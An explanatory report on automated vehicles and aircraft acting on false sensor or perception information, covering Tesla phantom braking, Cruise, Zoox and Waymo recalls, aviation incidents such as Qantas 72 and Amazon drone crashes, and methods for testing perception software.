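NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency's closing summary, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports held by Tesla. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many were driving in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes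 and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

Those descriptions cover a wide range of severity. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a mild deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second is nearly 9 m/s², about as hard as the Volvo in Tempe could brake. The same complaint could therefore describe a nuisance or an emergency stop that ended early.

NHTSA doesn't establish what the software had detected, so the claim that cars braked for phantom objects is inferred from the empty road. A wrong speed limit could also make a car slow down for no visible reason. The best clue to the cause is that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A shadow can look like an object in a camera image but returns no radar echo, so dropping radar would remove one way to tell them apart. This explanation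 is plausible but unproven. The number of complaints also rose and fell with publicity, including a recall, news stories and the opening of the inquiry.

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry without requiring any action, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. The fall in reports is encouraging, though owners may also have stopped reporting a problem they had learned to override.

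Unneeded braking is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may not slow down in time to avoid a collision. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes in the same way, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time.

| What the car in front does | Gap lost | Time gap needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Drops from 70 to 50 mph | 13 m | 0.4 s |
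| Stops from 25 mph | 17 m | 1.5 s |

By this arithmetic, a Tesla that briefly loses 20 mph on a highway will be hit only by a driver following extremely closely. A robotaxi that brakes suddenly to a stop on a city street will be hit by any driver less than 1.5 seconds behind, a common gap in traffic. This may be why the Tesla inquiry found no collisions, while two inquiries into robotaxis found some.

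The larger of the two concerned Cruise. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA examined 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software had braked hard and concluded that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of those crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and resulted in injury. The 7,632 occasions include every time the braking passed a set threshold, whether or not it was needed, so the crash rate for needless braking alone could be much higher than 10 in 7,632.

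The smaller inquiry concerned Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the company's cars. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox (2025) describes two of them, which happened days apart in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a Zoox test car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision, and the resulting braking contributed to the crash.

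The cyclist and the motorcyclist were both real, and the software in each car overestimated the danger they posed. This is often called *phantom braking*, a term also used when a car brakes for an object that isn't there. The two errors look identical to a person in the following vehicle, but they need different fixes. Radar might help rule out a shadow on the road, but a second sensor won't help if all the sensors correctly detect a motorcycle.

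### Hazards that the software saw and drove into

The flood recall followed the clearest planning error among these incidents. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt.

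The software had enough information to stop, but it wrongly treated slowing down as an adequate response, so a better water detector would not have prevented this. Some uncertainty remains, because the report describes the water as "potentially" impassable, and the depth of muddy water is hard to judge from above. But that uncertainty favours stopping, since a needless stop causes some delay and a risk of being hit from behind, while misjudging the depth can destroy the car and kill anyone in it.

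The recall covers only higher-speed roads, where the software "may slow but not stop". Stopping in a fast lane is riskier than stopping on a side street, so the software may have been weighing the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing, though Waymo doesn't say so.

Waymo's immediate correction did not change the cars' faulty decision-making. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. All 3,791 cars had this interim remedy when Waymo filed the report on 6 May, and the company was still developing a permanent one. The restriction is sensible as long as Waymo can use forecasts and maps to identify a flood before a car reaches it. If it misses one, the car will still have the behaviour that led to the recall.

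Another Waymo recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its warning lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The utility pole is harder to classify. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden pole at 8 mph, as The Robot Report described. The poles stood at road level, with no kerb around them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) says that such a collision needed four conditions at once:

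- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the part where cars drive.
- The perception system had given the pole a low *damage score*.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but judging by its name, it seems to estimate how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs something like it, because otherwise it would brake for every drifting plastic bag and expose the people behind it to the hazard described above. But if a solid object gets a low score, the planner may let the car hit it.

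The pole was on the list, apparently in the right place, but with the wrong score. This is a perception error by the definition used here, because the score was part of the description of the surroundings. But the planner also chose a path through an object on the list, and the map did not rule that path out. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all 672 affected cars had both updates by 6 June.

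*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the same alley without trouble, and that the combination of pulling over and a misleading map led to the crash. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which Waymo's recall report doesn't explain. The most likely explanation is that the other three conditions rarely occurred together, so the low score had no visible effect until they did.

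### Thirteen drives into construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed or partly closed sections of freeway 13 times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events.

The first six incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp, drove past them and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

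The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, after the Phoenix events had prompted those changes. Cars drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It doesn't say how many of the seven incidents had each cause, or what the other hazards were.

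The two causes need different repairs. If a car doesn't recognise a line of cones as a closed lane, its designers need to improve recognition. If it recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid another danger, they need to change how the planner ranks the two dangers. Waymo did both. It also made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is probably the most useful change because it limits the harm even when recognition is uncertain. Other changes gave the cars better information about planned closures and more help from remote staff.

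There were no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 cars had the new software.

### How far to trust the sorting

Speed explains the severity of these incidents better than whether the car missed an object or made a planning error. The two Teslas hit their obstacles at more than 70 mph, while the Waymo car hit the pole at 8 mph and the Cruise car was traveling at about 10 mph. A car has nearly 80 times as much kinetic energy at 71 mph as at 8 mph. The Waymo cars in the construction zones were driving "at speed" on freeways where people could have been working, which makes those events more worrying than several that ended in a collision.

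The cases also can't show which kind of error is most common. An error leads to a recall only if somebody notices it, and when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no damage to report. The size of a recall doesn't indicate how often a fault occurred either. Waymo recalled 444 cars over two collisions in 2023 and 3,791 over one flooded car in 2026. The second recall was larger mainly because Waymo's fleet had grown.

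A more basic weakness is that manufacturers write the recall reports. The standard form has a space for describing the cause, but it is blank or marked "not reported" in all six reports on the bus, the towed pickup, the pole, the flood, the construction zones and the smoke. The available information about the causes comes from the manufacturers' own descriptions of the defect and the repair. Phrases such as "failing to recognize" and "inappropriately prioritizing" summarize logs that outsiders haven't seen.

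Companies also have reasons to describe a fault as narrow and already fixed, and some dispute that there was a fault at all. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which followed the inquiry into hard braking, that it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed only to end the matter. It counted eight collisions that may be related, while NHTSA counted ten. Zoox told NHTSA that its two braking faults were not defects, but filed a recall anyway. These disputes show how much a recall depends on negotiation, though they don't mean that the companies were wrong.

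A company's repairs are somewhat better evidence of what failed than its descriptions, because it has little reason to rewrite a component that works. Cruise reduced its hard braking by changing perception, prediction and planning together. Its report lists three possible triggers, including less precise sensor readings when another road user was very close behind. This suggests some incidents don't originate in a single stage. A small position error can make a forecast somewhat worse, which can then cause a cautious planner to make an emergency stop.

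NTSB reports are independent and much more thorough, but the agency looks for the cause of a crash, which may not be the software's error. For example, the Williston crash would be classified under human inattention if sorted by probable cause.

Separating perception errors from planning errors will become harder as carmakers move to end-to-end networks, which may not keep a list of detected objects. Because Waymo's software recorded detections separately from decisions, the company could report that its car had detected the floodwater and driven on. If a single network had driven the car, the log might contain only images of water and a command to slow down. Investigators could run altered versions of the scene through the network to see what changed its behaviour, but they could only infer what it had recognised.

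## What went wrong in aircraft incidents

The best-documented aircraft incidents of this kind involve conventional, hand-written software. Investigators did not cite a learned component as a cause in any of the findings described below. The incidents are still relevant because in each one automation acted on false information about the world, and investigators could often work out why.

| Incident | False report | Command that followed | Harm |
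|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Wing at a dangerously steep angle to the air | Nose down, twice | At least 119 injured |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Height of −8 feet | Engines to idle | 9 dead, 120 injured |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX flights, 2018 and 2019 | Wing at a dangerously steep angle to the air | Nose down, repeatedly | 346 dead |
| Aurora test aircraft, 2019 | Aircraft on the ground | Lift motors to idle | Aircraft damaged |
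| Two Amazon MK30 drones, 2024 | Drone on the ground | Propellers off | Both drones crashed |
| Flights into Washington, 2025 | Another aircraft close by | Advice to the crew to take evasive action | Some aborted landings |

### A filter with a gap

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that measured its speed, height and motion began mixing brief false values, or *spikes*, with correct ones. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. After another two minutes, the aircraft suddenly pitched nose down.

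The spikes that did the damage were in the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls and loses lift if this angle gets too large, so the A330's flight control computers lower the nose when the reading is too high. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how the computers screened the readings:

1. They compared the values from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
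2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they returned to the live readings.

A single short spike ended before the third step. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, it arrived just as the computers returned to live readings, and they used it in the calculation. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike was 50, the average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which an airliner stalls. The middle of the three values would still be 2 degrees, so always using the middle value would have excluded one faulty unit's spikes whatever their timing. Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could not affect it, according to an ATSB safety notice (2011).

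The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The captain immediately pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit's processor had probably labelled one quantity's value as another, such as an altitude as an angle of attack. The unit marked this data as valid, and none of its self-tests checked for mislabelling. The flight control computers therefore received wrong values in the right format with no warning, much as a planner does when a trained network misreads an unfamiliar scene. Investigators never found what triggered the fault. They thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference unlikely, and they lacked the evidence to tell whether a high-energy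 particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip.

The captain had noticed that his display showed fluctuating speed and altitude, and that the aircraft was giving both stall and overspeed warnings. He switched to the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady. But before the first pitch-down, no caution message suggested a problem with the flight controls, so he had no reason to expect one.

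Uber's test car in Tempe also used a short fixed delay to handle false data. The car postponed braking, whereas the Airbus system postponed using a suspect reading. Either delay can be reasonable for a brief glitch, but both designs failed when the problem was still present at the end of the delay.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s did not reveal the gap in Airbus's filter. The gap led to a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB found that this rate was within the certification limit for an event of that severity, even though the filter's logic was flawed.

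### One sensor in control

The computers on Qantas 72 compared three sources, a check that was missing on the Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 that crashed while approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. A week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board announced that the reading from the left radio altimeter, which measures height from radio echoes off the ground, had jumped from 1,950 feet to −8 feet during the approach. No airliner can descend that fast. At 1,400 feet per minute, the rate the crew had selected for part of the approach, the descent would have taken about 84 seconds. The right radio altimeter and the pressure altimeter were both correct, according to the preliminary report republished by the UK Flight Safety Committee (2009).

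The *autothrottle*, which sets engine power automatically, used the left height reading. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, it normally cuts power for touchdown, in a mode called "retard flare", when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its wing flaps set for landing. The flaps were already far enough out, so the false height triggered this mode. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its descent path. With the engines at idle, this slowed the aircraft until it stalled and crashed short of the runway. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

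The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, according to Dekker (2023), a human factors report on the crash. But they could not have learned from their manuals or training that the autothrottle depended on it. The cockpit had no failure warning and no display that distinguished "retard flare" from the autothrottle's other modes. Air traffic control had also brought the aircraft in high, so it had to descend steeply to reach the normal path. Low engine power is expected in a steep descent, which probably hid the fault at first.

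In its summary of the final report, the Flight Safety Foundation puts more weight on the crew's failure to follow procedures, chiefly their neglect of signs that they should abandon the landing. That criticism is fair, because pilots can abandon an approach without knowing why the speed is falling. But it doesn't address the design problem that one altimeter could cut the power of a descending aircraft even though two correct height measurements were available on board.

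The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its MCAS software was meant to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s, and the original version used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. False readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and everyone on both aircraft died. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and switch off the electric trim motor that caused it. But the same false reading also set off other warnings, which made the problem much harder to recognise. The Qantas crew, who faced a milder fault at a much greater height, also described constant alarms as a serious distraction.

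### Software that registered a landing in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was about to land at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it switched off all six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. The NTSB's probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to DroneDJ (2025), the agency told reporters that the drones had wrongly registered a touchdown.

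The sources agree that a false height reading led to the shutdown in Pendleton, but the trigger remains in doubt. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the software update made the drones' lidar more easily confused by rain, and that light rain was falling. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. When Amazon paused deliveries in early 2025, it blamed dust in Arizona for occasional interference with an altitude sensor and said it had seen no safety problem in flight.

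As a backup, the previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called *squat switches*, that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Under the old rule, a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough for the software to accept a landing.

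Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, and said it had found ways to replicate the switches. Its caution about hindsight is reasonable. However, Claims Journal also reports that Amazon's later fix used several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause a crash, which suggests that the drones had previously lacked adequate protection against such errors.

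Squat switches alone do not prevent false landing detection, as an earlier crash shows. In June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing an uncrewed prototype of a passenger aircraft in Manassas, Virginia. During an automatic landing, its eight lift motors went to idle too early and it dropped onto the runway. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the software registered a landing if either the squat switches closed or it detected a spike in acceleration, and strong vibration produced the spike. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing software did not use it to detect the ground in that test.

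The rule for combining sensors can matter more than the number of sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per flight of falsely reporting a landing and the same chance of missing a real one, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for registering a landing | Chance of a false landing | Chance of a missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
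| Either of two sensors | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least two of three sensors | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 33 million |

Aurora's rule resembles the second row. It is very good at detecting a landing, but the second sensor makes false detections more likely. The two-out-of-three vote greatly reduces both missed landings and false detections.

These figures are only illustrative, and they hold only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Dust that confuses one lidar can also confuse another beside it. A lidar and a mechanical switch are less likely to fail for the same reason, so the MK27's combination is stronger than three lidars would be. The two MK30 crashes, four minutes apart, also show that a second copy of the same design offers little protection.

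### Aircraft that were not there

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist. The warnings came from TCAS, the airliners' collision avoidance system, which does not use machine learning.

Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the US Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on the radio band that TCAS uses, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned the Navy and the Secret Service not to. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. But House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA found the Secret Service had operated a counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. The radio interference is well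 supported, but the Secret Service's role is disputed.

One crew reported an alert at about 1,200 feet. Some flights abandoned their landings, according to *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026). The crews had good reason to take the warnings seriously, because 67 people had died in a mid-air collision near the same airport about a month earlier.

TCAS gives instructions to pilots, who then decide how to move the aircraft, whereas the Qantas computers moved the controls themselves. The pilot provides some protection, but not much at 1,200 feet, where a crew has little time to look for the other aircraft and ignoring a real warning could lead to a collision. An abandoned landing is usually safe, but it adds work for the crew and controllers, and a sudden climb to avoid a phantom aircraft could bring the plane closer to a real one.

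### Whether a learned component has caused a crash

*Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the Pendleton crashes to an "AI malfunction". This is weak evidence, because the entry's summary is marked as AI-generated and the NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions only a software update. Lidar can measure height without a trained network, but Amazon has declined to explain how its altitude sensing works, so it may include a learned component.

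Two later accidents involving uncrewed aircraft made by Pyka have more ordinary explanations. According to RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*, a software error in March 2025 put a Pelican into its aborted take-off mode, which reduced the throttle too early and caused a hard landing. In March 2026, a Pelican Cargo hit a tree while descending to land. The record copied by NTSB Reports (2026) attributes the crash to an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission planning software. The operator had missed a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the aircraft had no obstacle sensor.

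A more likely place to look for an error by a learned component is a pair of collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, when two MK30s hit the same crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's factual account:

- At about 6:58, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop and saw no obstruction.
- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up the crane.
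- At 9:49, the crane operator felt the first drone hit.
- At about 9:58, the second drone hit while the operator was looking into the first collision.

Ground crews scanned only twice a day, so a crane could stand in the flight path for hours before anyone at Amazon recorded it. The planned altitude was about 200 feet. The operator estimated that the crane's top was at 197 feet and that the drones hit it between 150 and 165 feet. The first collision did not stop the second flight, which hit the crane nine minutes later.

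The factual account does not explain why the drones failed to avoid the crane or describe what their onboard sensors reported. The drones may have missed the crane, detected it too late, or not been looking for fixed obstacles at that stage of the flight. Earlier that year, Amazon had said it tested obstacle avoidance by putting up a crane in a drone's path. If the drones use a trained network to recognise obstacles, as many camera-based systems do, the failure could be a missed detection by that network. Investigators would need the sensor logs to establish that.

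### Commands stronger than the evidence

In the Turkish Airlines, Aurora, Pendleton and 2025 Pelican accidents, software applied a command meant for a different phase of flight. Idling the engines is correct at touchdown but disastrous at 1,000 feet. Because the software switches from one phase to another all at once, a single false number can cut engine power from enough to fly to almost none.

The evidence the software needs before it cuts power should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a drone has landed, *F* the harm from cutting power in the air, and *D* the harm from leaving the propellers on for another second after a landing. Cutting power is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *D*). If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a second's delay, the software should be more than 99.9 per cent sure. One lidar reading may not justify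 that confidence, and waiting for a second source does little harm. The threshold is lower if a person is standing next to the drone, because the propellers could injure them during the delay.

Cross-checking is harder when a learned component supplies the false report. On Qantas 72, one unit was faulty and two were correct, so comparing them could expose the error. Three copies of the same trained network, given the same scene, will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. A useful check requires a source that fails differently, such as a radar or a network trained separately on other data.

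Repairs to a neural network are also harder to verify. Airbus could identify the timing of the spikes that defeated its filter and rewrite the rule, and the ATSB was confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. Engineers can retrain a network on the scenes it got wrong, but they have no single rule to correct, and the retraining may change its behaviour in other scenes. Even in the Qantas case, investigators never found what triggered the unit's fault, but they knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation. Learned components in aircraft have no comparable service record.

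## Testing before release and what it can prove

Before release, developers test the software on the road or in flight, score its perception against labelled recordings and run it in simulated traffic. For a few small networks, they also prove mathematically that certain outputs cannot occur. Only road and flight tests measure the rate of real harm directly, and measuring the rate of deaths this way requires more distance than any developer can cover before release.

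### How much evidence mileage can give

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without causing a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. When *n* is large enough that this chance is 5 per cent, a car with a rate of *r* or worse is unlikely to finish the test without causing a death. If the car does finish without one, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below *r*. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 20 ÷ *r*, or about 3/*r*.

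American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed for more demanding claims and for less serious events.

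| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

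The first row assumes that no one dies during the test. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Besides being impractical, the test in the last row would kill about 99 people, even if the fleet really was 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Crashes and injuries are frequent enough for test mileage to provide useful evidence about their rates, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

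The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. This is right in principle, since two deaths in one car are not independent events, but it changes the answer by only 6 per cent.

The assumption of a constant rate matters much more. It requires the software and the mix of roads to stay the same throughout the test. A new software release can break that assumption, as one did before the Cruise bus collision. Repeating one route also provides limited evidence. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even if they had hit nobody on those drives, the 3/*r* rule would have supported only a claim of fewer than one such collision in about 17,000 drives.

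Flight testing cannot practically show that an airliner system meets a common target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. The Airbus A330 fleet had flown about 1 per cent of those hours when the gap in its filter put Qantas 72 into a dive.

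NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly different target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which means an average of ten billion hours before the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies of the software running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

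Testers could instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

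Another way to show that failures are very rare would be to run two separately written programs side by side. If each failed less than once in about 32,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. A hundred machines could test one such program in 40 days. But the calculation assumes independence, and two teams can misread the same requirement and make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

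### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers can learn much more per mile by examining the perception software's individual errors. They usually run the software on recorded drives in which people have marked every object, and a program pairs each detection with a nearby marked object. Unpaired detections count as phantoms, and unpaired objects count as misses. *Precision* is the share of detections that are real, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the software found. The standard score, *mean average precision*, averages precision across recall levels and then across object classes.

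This score does not reflect where the errors are. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*). A detector that finds 97 vehicles out of 100 can therefore be more dangerous than one that finds 95.

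*Planner-aware metrics* weight each error by its effect on what the car would do next. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed an early one, which works like this:

1. Train a planning network on recorded driving, until it can predict from a map and an object list where a car will be over the next few seconds. They used 1.2 million recorded paths.
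2. Give the network the true object list and note the probability *P* of each future position.
3. Give it the detector's list and note the new probability *Q* of each position.
4. Add up *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all positions and moments. The total is zero if the detector's errors change nothing.

When the woman steps out from behind the van, a simplified planner might have only two options, slowing down or keeping its speed. Given the true list of objects, it might assign a probability of 90 per cent to slowing down and 10 per cent to keeping its speed. If the detector misses her and these probabilities become 10 and 90 per cent, the score is about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a car parked in a side street and they become 89 and 11 per cent, the score is about 0.0005. Both misses would lower recall by the same amount.

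The metric gave more weight to missed vehicles that were close or moving fast, even though this weighting was not built in. When its assessment of a scene differed from that of standard metrics, people agreed with it 79 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging, but it measures agreement with human intuition about danger, and the study did not count collisions.

The metric also doesn't account for how dangerous a change of plan is. A phantom that raised the probability of braking from 10 to 90 per cent would score 1.76, the same as missing the woman. The score also depends on the planner's weaknesses. If the planner doesn't respond to cyclists, failing to detect them has no effect on the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) accepts this dependence, advises developers to validate the planner first, and warns against comparing scores from different planners. A company can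 still use the metric to compare two detectors on its own car, but a regulator can't use it to compare companies with different planners.

Other metrics don't require a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) still uses average precision but counts only visible objects that are relevant to the car's path. It measures position errors at an object's corners because planning depends on how much room the car has.

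Kaul and colleagues convert each error into the braking it would require. For a phantom at distance *R*, a car approaching at speed *v* that reacts after time *t* must brake at *v*²/(2(*R* − *vt*)). A car at 50 km/h with a stationary phantom 40 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would have to brake at 2.7 m/s², which passengers would notice. The score for a phantom is the average braking required multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. The score for a missed object is the highest braking required at any moment of the miss, because one such moment is enough for a collision. A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

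They applied the scores to three detectors on two public sets of recorded drives. The results for cars in one set, nuScenes, show that a count of errors can leave out a lot of information.

| Detector | Phantom cars | Total needless slowing (m/s) | Missed cars | Total peak braking demand (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
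| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT reported fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and would have caused 50% more needless slowing. BEVFusion had almost no phantoms but the most misses, a trade-off that a combined "hallucination rate" would hide. Part of that difference may come from the settings, because all three detectors ran at the same confidence threshold, which doesn't mean the same thing for each.

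Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. Many of the rest are harmless too. Their collision filter ignores lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were off the recorded car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The phantom score also becomes physically unrealistic when an error persists. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h of lost speed, because the recorded car never braked and the score kept adding up the braking required. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for picking out errors worth examining and not for certification, which seems right.

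### What simulation adds

A recording can't show what would have happened if the car had acted on the error. Developers need a simulator to find that out, and it also lets them produce rare events on demand.

The simplest method is to replay a recorded scene with new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. The replay is accurate only until the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will keep going and pass through it, unless the simulator replaces the driver behind with a model that can react. The outcome then depends partly on how realistically that model brakes.

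Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so engineers also search for failures. They describe a scene with a few numbers, such as a pedestrian's walking speed and the moment she steps out, and an optimiser adjusts them to bring the car closer to a collision. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the share of runs that end in a collision is not a crash rate, because the search favours dangerous conditions. To recover a rate, engineers weight each run by how common its conditions are on real roads relative to how often the search picked them. If pedestrians step out in a certain way 1,000 times as often in the search as on real roads, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of one. Estimates of how often such events happen on real roads are often little better than guesses, and the final rate can't be more accurate than those estimates.

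The other difficulty is simulating the sensors. A simulator has to generate camera images and lidar returns for the perception software to process, and a trained network may respond differently to an artificial image than to a photograph of the same street because of differences a person wouldn't notice. Dirt on a lens, glare from a wet road and weak lidar returns from dark clothing are all hard to reproduce. Engineers can measure the gap by staging a scene on a test track, recreating it in the simulator and comparing the objects the software detects in each. Agreement in one scene is only modest evidence that the results will agree in another.

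A *perception error model* avoids the problem by not simulating the sensors. It takes the simulator's perfect object list, adds errors at rates fitted to a real perception system, and passes the result to the planner. This takes far less computing than generating images, and it lets engineers test directly which errors the planner can tolerate.

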